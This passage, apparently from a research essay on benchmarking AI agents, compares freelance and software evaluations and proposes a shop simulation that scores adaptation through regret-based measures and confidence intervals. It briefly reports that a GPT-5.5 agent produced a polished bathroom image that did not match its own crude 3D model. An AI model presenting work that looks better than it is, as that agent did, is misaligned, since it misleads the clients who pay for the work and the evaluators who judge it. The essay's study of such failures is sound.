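The two tests cover different work and use different standards. METR's suite is mostly software and has no animation, and work that passes an automatic check may still be rejected by a paying client. The low rate therefore shows that METR's figure doesn't reliably predict success at remote work in general, but not that the figure is wrong for software.

Task length was a poor predictor of success on the freelance projects, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human time increased. Agents failed at some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Opus 4.6 had only ten successes and Fable 38, so a slight decline would be hard to detect, though one as steep as on METR's tasks would probably still have been visible for Fable.

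The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It set the judge's threshold so that the judge's pass rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human figure, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, more than twice the human figure. It still ranked the models almost perfectly.

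One reason is that the judge has the same weaknesses as the agents. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its own crude 3D model. The judge could notice the mismatch only by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, which current agents do poorly.

### What could explain the gaps

Lee lists several features of real workplaces that most benchmarks leave out: tasks depend on other tasks and on other people, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the work is finished. METR (2026) adds context to this list, because most of its own tasks don't require knowledge of an existing codebase. These features overlap with the conditions under which Aampe expects language models to fail, but that doesn't make every gap between benchmarks and real work evidence for Aampe's view.

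The Remote Labor Index suggests that agents can fail at real work for reasons other than poor adaptation. Its projects have clear briefs and include the necessary files. The agent doesn't have to persuade a colleague or wait weeks for a result, and the client doesn't change the request halfway through. Agents still failed at more than 84% of the projects. The more likely causes are weak visual skills, trouble operating professional software and an inability to recognise poor work.

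Models train extensively on work that a program can grade, which may explain why they did worse on the judgment tasks of Kinniment and colleagues. Such training could also cause automatically scored benchmarks to overstate performance in real work, even if real work were no more complex than the benchmark tasks.

OpenAI's figures don't separate several possible explanations. Working on code to run finished models may require more knowledge of existing systems than monitoring a training run, but it may also take longer or be harder. The content of the researchers' interventions would be more informative. If researchers mostly supplied facts that the agent couldn't have known, missing context was the main problem. If they mostly changed what they were asking for, the goal was unclear. If they pointed out errors that were already visible in the results, the agent had failed to use feedback.

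A small experiment provides some evidence of that last problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both results.

The agents could have an AI tool review their drafts, and these reviews included many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of trying another approach. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction after that, although they finished with more than half of their API budget unspent. The criticism arrived while they still had time and money to act on it, so late feedback can't explain why they didn't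 change direction.

These are failures to adapt in realistic work, and they are stronger evidence against language models than a low automation rate is. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approach.

To separate the explanations, a tester could take jobs that agents fail at and remove one difficulty at a time.

| Difficulty | In the lamp shop | Version without it |
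|---|---|---|
| Unclear goal | The owner asks the agent to "do something about the slow sellers" | The owner asks it to sell 30 old lamps by Friday without making a loss |
| Missing context | The owner has promised a customer a refund by phone | The promise is in the shop's records |
| Other people | A courier ignores two emails about a lost parcel | The courier replies at once |
| Late feedback | An advert affects sales a week later | The effect appears the next morning |

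If success rose sharply only when the owner stated the goal clearly, better instructions would help the shop more than a better model would. The tester should also give every version to people who have never worked in the shop. Project Vend's customers talked an agent into steep discounts, but without such a comparison, it's hard to know how often they would have persuaded a new shop assistant. If delaying the advert's effect lowered the agent's success by 30 points and the newcomers' by five, that would be good evidence for Aampe's claim about late feedback, whereas a 30-point drop for both would mean the delay made the job harder for everyone.

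## Building a performance definition step by step

Researchers have already published most of the parts of a testable definition of agentic behaviour, but separately. The following definition combines them. It is a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole:

*An agent's level in a family of environments is the highest level of complexity at which it sustains its performance, gains from feedback and recovers from unannounced changes, all in at least 80% of its runs.*

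The closest precedent is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which defines an agent's autonomy as the highest task complexity at which its success rate exceeds a chosen threshold with statistical confidence. The paper measures complexity mainly by the number of distinct steps, because environmental change is hard to estimate from a benchmark's task descriptions. A tester who builds the environment can set the amount of change directly.

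The definition doesn't cover what happens inside the agent, so it can't resolve Kagan and colleagues' objection that behaviour may hide a system's capacity. A level describes what one model achieved in one harness.

### A shop with five levels

The tester first chooses a family of environments, meaning many versions generated from the same rules, because developers could learn the surprises in a single fixed shop. For *AdaExploreBench*, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated 256 test versions and 1,000 training versions of problems in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing. In each, a hidden rule determines which of four actions is best, and the rule changes partway through without notice.

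The earlier lamp shop example needs some adjustment before it can test adaptation. Supplier A raised its price from $6 to $11 on day 11, while supplier B charged $7 throughout. If this happened in every version, an agent could earn $2,000 without reading any invoices by following a schedule written in advance (ten days with A, then twenty with B). The tester therefore adds an equal number of decoy versions, in which B raises its price instead.

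No schedule suits both cases. The best one, buying from A throughout, earns $400 in half the versions and $2,400 in the decoys, or $1,400 on average. A shopkeeper who reads the invoices averages $2,200.

Mathematicians who study optimisation call this kind of advantage the *adaptivity gap*. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) defines it as the worst-case ratio, over a class of problems, between the performance of the best adaptive policy and that of the best non-adaptive one. The ratio is 1.57 in the shop with decoys and 1 in the shop without them. *Maximizing Stochastic Monotone Submodular Functions* (2009) points out that when the gap is close to 1, not adapting loses little. An environment with a gap that small can't test adaptation, however difficult it is.

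Next, the tester raises one dimension of complexity and keeps the others fixed. *MDP Playground* (2019) did this for simpler learning programs by letting testers adjust each source of difficulty independently. In the shop, the tester could delay invoices and sales reports by 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days. Unlike the harder levels of EconEvals, longer delays don't give the agent more to discover.

To compare levels, the tester needs a common scale:

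score = (agent − baseline) / (person − baseline).

Researchers have long used a version of this formula for video games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) sets 0 at the score of random play and 1 at a human expert's score. Random play sets the zero too low for testing adaptation. For example, AdaExploreBench also sets 0 at random choices, but its four actions run from weak to strong and near misses earn partial credit, so an agent that always picked a middle action would probably score above 0 without learning anything. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) took a better approach because its 37 baseline players included some that always take the same action.

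The proposal sets 0 at the score of the best fixed policy the tester can find and 1 at the score of an informed person. This person has practised in other versions and knows that a supplier may raise its price, but not which one or when. The tester scores only the versions in which supplier A raises its price, so with no delay the scale runs from $400 to $2,000.

Delay costs the person money too, because each extra day with A loses $20 instead of earning $60, a difference of $80. With a 16-day delay, even a perfect shopkeeper earns only $720 in the month. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* reused human scores from the original games for its altered versions, although it says that retesting people would be correct. Reusing the original human score in the shop would give the perfect shopkeeper a score of 0.2 at the hardest level.

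Even with new human scores, the scale would shrink from $1,600 to $320, and hesitating for one day would lower the score by 0.25 instead of 0.05, so an agent that stayed equally quick would appear to get worse. The tester can prevent this by extending each run by the length of the delay, from 30 days at the first level to 46 at the fifth. This keeps the person's lead over the fixed policy at $1,600 at every level.

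Runs should also continue to the end. *AhaBench* (2026) tested a fixed restocking policy in a simulated shop, where it lost $257 over a normal year but $87 in a setting with incidents. The second loss was smaller only because the simulation stopped after 50 days, when the policy had gone 20 days without a successful order.

The model, harness and token budget stay the same throughout, and the tester publishes all three, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* recommends. The budget has to cover the longest runs.

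The agent gets no warning of the price rise. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a good method for choosing changes in environments more complex than the shop. They take a command-line task that a model has solved, find an assumption the solution relied on, such as being able to write to a certain folder, and break it. They keep the changed task only if the old solution fails and a revised one succeeds. On tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, these changes lowered the average success rate of seven models from 56.2% to 39.8%.

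They also made a third version in which they told the agent what had changed but not how to respond. This recovered a substantial fraction of the lost performance. A similar version of the shop could include an email about the price rise.

Finally, the tester repeats the runs, because a single good month could be luck. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) counts consistent outcomes on repeated attempts as part of reliability.

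### Three measures

*Sustained performance* compares late results with early ones. The tester divides the agent's profit by the informed person's profit for the first ten days and again for the last ten, then divides the late ratio by the early one. Using the person's profit for the same days prevents the price rise itself from counting as a decline. The threshold is 0.9. This measure is useless alone because an agent that consistently earns a tenth of what the person does would pass.

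*Adaptation gain* is the score with feedback minus the score without it. To get the second score, the tester runs a blind copy of the agent, which can see its own orders but no invoices, sales figures or complaints. The threshold is 0.5.

Without the blind copy, it's easy to mistake improvement for learning from results. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) gave six models records of their earlier attempts and the reward for each. The models improved, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomised or removed the rewards. Shuffled or corrupted records also worked as well as real ones.

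Other recent evidence is more favourable to language models. In *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), models chose which genes to test next to find those with a particular effect. In the control condition, they saw which genes had already been tested but not the results. Earlier work had found that several agents were largely insensitive to such results, but current leading models learned from them, and a model trained specifically for this kind of search learned more. Leaving results out is a cleaner control than randomising them, because false results could mislead an agent.

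The gain can be negative. In *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making* (2025), two small models navigated simple grids and generally did worse as they received more kinds of feedback. The gain can also be misleadingly large if the blind copy makes a foolish choice, such as ordering nothing. The tester should therefore count a blind score below 0 as 0.

*Recovery time* is the number of days between the change and the start of the first seven-day period in which the agent averages at least 90% of what the person earns after adjusting. An agent passes if it takes at most three days longer than the person to recover. Averaging over seven days makes it less likely that one lucky day of sales counts as recovery.

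Older work on simulated worlds uses similar measures. *NovelGym* (2024) measures the immediate drop after a change separately from performance after adapting, and *NovGrid* (2022) counts the interactions a program needs before its performance settles. Measuring recovery has proved difficult, though. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) reports an unsuccessful attempt to devise a recovery measure.

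In one invented run with a two-day delay, A raises its price on day 11. The person finds out on day 13 and switches to B, earning $1,960 over 32 days. The fixed policy earns $360. The agent earns $76 a day until the price rise, then loses $20 a day for four days. It switches on day 15 and earns $55 a day from then on, for a total of $1,670. Its blind copy stays with A and earns $340.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
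|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained performance | (550 / 600) / (760 / 800) | 0.96 | At least 0.9 |
| Adaptation gain | (1,670 − 360) / 1,600 − 0 | 0.82 | At least 0.5 |
| Recovery time | 4 days, against 2 for the person | 2 days longer | At most 3 days longer |

The run passes. An agent that lost track of its stock in the final week could fail the first measure and still pass the other two.

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring all this in current models. Its benchmark, ReScopeBench, has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, with 26 unannounced changes. Each of 20 models worked through the tasks twice, once keeping its notes and once with them cleared after every task.

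| Model | Notes cleared | Notes kept | First task after a change, notes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |

Keeping notes helped the best models a great deal, and more than in any of the earlier tests of learning between tasks. This is partly because Huang and colleagues set the budget too low for agents to rediscover everything in each task. Agents received feedback within tasks in both conditions, so the gain reflects only the benefit of retained experience. Each model had only one run per condition in each application.

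Their results also show why recovery needs its own measure. The average advantage from keeping notes fell by 36.0 points when a change moved or renamed resources, and by 36.6 points when a change affected which tools worked. By the fourth affected task, the advantage was within 0.2 points of its old level in the first case but still 8.7 points below it in the second. These changes happened in different applications, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

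Huang and colleagues measure recovery by checking the agent's notes. If the notes are fully correct after task τ in a window of L tasks, the agent scores 100(L − τ + 1)/L. An agent that corrects its notes after the third of eight tasks scores 75. Profit suits a performance-based definition better, because an agent can correct its notes and still ignore them.

### Regret in a changing world

The scale is closely related to *dynamic regret*, which *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) traces to work by Zinkevich in 2003. Dynamic regret adds up what an agent loses by not making the best choice at each moment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives it as the expected value of

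Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ*) − r(sₜ, aₜ)],

where r is the reward, sₜ is the situation at time t, aₜ is the agent's action, and aₜ* is the action of the policy that is best at that time. *Static regret* compares the agent with the best single choice in hindsight. In the 30-day shop, that choice is to buy from B throughout.

| Shopkeeper | Profit | Dynamic regret | Static regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to B on day 11 | $2,000 | $0 | −$200 |
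| Switches to B on day 12 | $1,920 | $80 | −$120 |
| Switches to B on day 15 | $1,680 | $320 | $120 |
| Always buys from B | $1,800 | $200 | $0 |
| Always buys from A | $400 | $1,600 | $1,400 |

Without adapting, an agent can reach zero static regret, but it can reach zero dynamic regret only if the best choice never changes or somebody guesses the changes in advance. This is why the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls guarantees on dynamic regret strictly stronger.

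If R is dynamic regret, the proposed score is

(R of the baseline − R of the agent) / (R of the baseline − R of the person).

The shopkeeper who switches on day 15 scores (1,600 − 320) / (1,600 − 0) = 0.8.

To report dynamic regret directly, without a human score, a tester would have to work out the best possible action at every moment. This is easy in the lamp shop but infeasible in most realistic environments. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) uses dynamic regret in a mathematical analysis of web agents, comparing each episode with the best policy for that episode.

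Some regret is also unavoidable. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2021) notes that in the worst case no method can make the average regret per step shrink towards zero. If suppliers set their prices at random every hour, even the best shopkeeper would keep choosing wrongly. Theorists therefore allow more regret when the environment changes more. The informed person serves a similar purpose in the proposed scale, because unpredictable prices hurt that person's results too.

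*RetailBench* (2026) uses a more demanding comparison, a reference policy with privileged information about the simulated store. That policy ended with a net worth of 131,510. The best language model ended 107,159 lower, at about 19% of the reference. This comparison does not measure how much of the shortfall an agent without the privileged information could have avoided.

*Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an agent's performance with how well it would have done if it had systematically changed its own behaviour, for example by checking the latest invoice before every order, rather than with the best possible policy. This would help a developer decide what to fix, but it doesn't put two agents on a common scale.

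### Problems in which the best agents never stop learning

Reinforcement learning usually treats learning as a search that ends once the agent finds a good policy. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines a different kind of problem, in which the best agents never stop learning.

The formal definition starts with a set of simple behaviours, called a *basis*. In the shop, it could contain "always buy from A" and "always buy from B". Any agent that chooses between the suppliers can be described as switching between these behaviours in response to experience. An agent has stopped searching if it eventually settles on one behaviour for ever, and is a continual learning agent if it never does. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning when all of its best agents are continual learning agents.

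In one of their examples, the environment has a 1 in 1,000 chance at every step of switching to another of ten sets of rules. They ran two versions of the same learning program, one that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate and one that adjusted them less and less until it stopped. Over 250 runs, the first earned more on average because the estimates the second had settled on soon became wrong.

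By this definition, the lamp shop with one price rise isn't a continual problem, because the best shopkeeper switches to B on day 11 and can stay there for good. It would be a continual problem only if the suppliers kept changing their prices indefinitely. A good longer test would therefore include several changes. Huang and colleagues used up to three changes in a series, and average scores after the later changes were at least as high as after the first, though the tasks differed.

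The definition is less useful for classifying agents, because the classification depends on the chosen basis. If the basis also contained "buy from whoever is cheaper today", a shopkeeper who followed that rule for ever would count as having stopped searching, even though their orders would be the same as before. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that practical constraints usually suggest a sensible basis. They also prove that no general procedure can determine whether an agent ever settles. No finite test can show that an agent will keep learning for ever, so the proposal measures only how well the agent adapts during the runs.

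### What 20 runs can establish

Suppose an agent has 20 scored runs at each level of the shop and passes all three measures in 19, 18, 15, 9 and 2 of them.

| Level | Delay | Runs passed | Pass rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 19 of 20 | 95% | 76% to 99% |
| 2 | 2 days | 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 3 | 4 days | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53% to 89% |
| 4 | 8 days | 9 of 20 | 45% | 26% to 66% |
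| 5 | 16 days | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3% to 30% |

Level 2 is the highest with a pass rate of at least 80%, so the agent's result is 2. The last column shows how uncertain that is. For a pass rate p in n runs, the ends of the Wilson interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this gives 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula gives 77% to 103%, which is impossible at the upper end. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for small evaluations, recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for this reason, and tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also support the Wilson interval.

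The agent's true pass rate at level 2 could therefore be well below 80%. It might even be below 80% at level 1, or above 80% at level 3. An agent with a true pass rate of 75% at some level would pass at least 16 of 20 runs about 41% of the time and be wrongly credited with that level.

A stricter rule would require a one-sided 95% lower bound above 80%. The fewest runs that can meet it is 14, all of them passes. An agent with a true rate of 80% would manage that with probability 0.8¹⁴ = 4.4%, and the exact lower bound is 0.05^(1/14) = 80.7%. Passing 13 out of 13 gives a bound of only 79.4%. With one failure, the agent needs 21 passes in 22 runs, and with two it needs 28 in 30. The tester has to fix the number of runs beforehand, because an agent that may continue until it meets the rule is more likely to pass by luck.

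This rule rejects many good agents. An agent that passes 90% of the time has only a 23% chance of passing 14 runs in a row. To give it an 80% chance of meeting the stricter rule, the tester needs roughly 80 runs per level. Five levels, with a blind copy of every run, would require about 800 runs. At $72 each, the cost per task for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the total would be about $57,600. Testing the levels in order and stopping at the first failure would reduce the cost.

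### Difficulties

Whoever chooses the environments and thresholds has a lot of influence over the result. The same agent would be at level 3 if the definition required success in 75% of runs, but at level 1 if it required 95%. As with the choice of frame that Abel and colleagues describe, no fact about the agent determines which threshold is right. A company selling agents shouldn't make these choices alone. The tester should fix them before seeing any results and publish the scores of every run, so that a shop owner who needs 95% can work out the level that applies.

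Developers will train agents on any test that becomes popular. Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 pairs of ordinary and changed tasks for training, and training on changed environments improved performance on unseen changed tasks. That improvement is real, so not all such training should count as cheating. Testers should still hold back some kinds of change and report a separate level for them.

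Ceilings are easier to deal with. If an agent passes every level, the tester can record its result as "at least 5" and add a level with a 32-day delay. The tester should keep scores above 1, since agents may well outperform people. A hidden ceiling is worse. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), one of 22 science tasks had a goal that the environment could never register as complete, so no agent could have scored above 95%. Testing every version on people would expose most such faults.

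Some strong agents don't need to adapt. Suppose an agent always buys from B because it distrusts the cheapest supplier. It earns $1,800 in the scored versions, for a high score of 0.875, but its blind copy earns the same. The adaptation gain is zero, so the agent fails. That's the correct result for a definition of adaptation, even though the owner may be happy with the profit. The tester should report such runs as "succeeded without adapting", separately from ordinary failures.

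The tester can also use the blind copies to check the baseline. A blind copy follows an open-loop policy in the sense of Li and colleagues, so over all versions, including the decoys, it can't beat the best fixed policy except by luck. If one clearly does, the tester has chosen too weak a baseline and needs to replace it.

Scoring agents only by how far their performance falls after a change would penalise strong agents in another way. In one set of tasks used by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded on almost the same share of changed tasks, 74.5% and 74.2%. But GPT-5.5 had started from 97.0% and DeepSeek from 89.4%, so GPT-5.5 had the larger drop and would be rated the worse adapter.

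Collecting human scores is probably the biggest practical obstacle. The one person who tried the original Vending-Bench needed five hours. At that rate, testing ten people at each of five levels would take 250 hours, not counting their practice. Existing benchmarks do much less human testing. *MerchantBench* (2026), which simulates a year of running an online shop, had three human participants, none of whom had run one before. Their results show how beginners do, but beginners aren't informed people under the definition.

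A cheaper plan is to use a good program to set a rough scale and test people only near the level where agents start to fail (levels 2 to 4 in the example). The tester should also report how often people pass. If informed people passed only 70% of their runs at level 3, the agent's 75% there would not be evidence that it performs worse than they do, even though its official level is 2.

### One number or a profile

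The result so far covers only late feedback. The tester could build similar levels for hidden information, speed of change and conflicting goals. An agent's levels on each of the four would then form its *profile*. Bent similarly places agents at a threshold, intermediate or advanced level on several dimensions.

| Dimension | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | 2 | 3 |
| Hidden information | 4 | 3 |
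| Speed of change | 3 | 2 |
| Conflicting goals | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A single number would hide the differences that matter to a buyer. An owner who relies on slow advertising campaigns should prefer Y, while one whose suppliers keep changing prices should prefer X. The average also isn't meaningful, because there is no basis for treating one level of delay as equal to one level of hidden information.

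A single number is easier to follow over time, as the popularity of METR's time horizon shows, and measuring it takes a quarter of the resources. It works best when the question is equally narrow. For example, the level for late feedback is enough to test Aampe's prediction about late feedback.

Even a full profile doesn't show how X handles difficulties in combination. X can handle a lot of hidden information and fairly fast change separately, but it may fail when a supplier it can't observe changes its prices every few days. Wang and colleagues found that removing the unannounced rule changes raised their models' average score by 6.2 points, while letting evidence accumulate without any effort by the agent raised it by 9.4. They tested these two adjustments separately, so their results don't show whether making both would raise the score by more or less than the sum of the two gains. In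 the shop, the tester could run X with hidden information at level 4 and speed of change at level 3 in the same month. If its pass rate fell below 80%, the owner would know not to rely on X when those two levels occur together.
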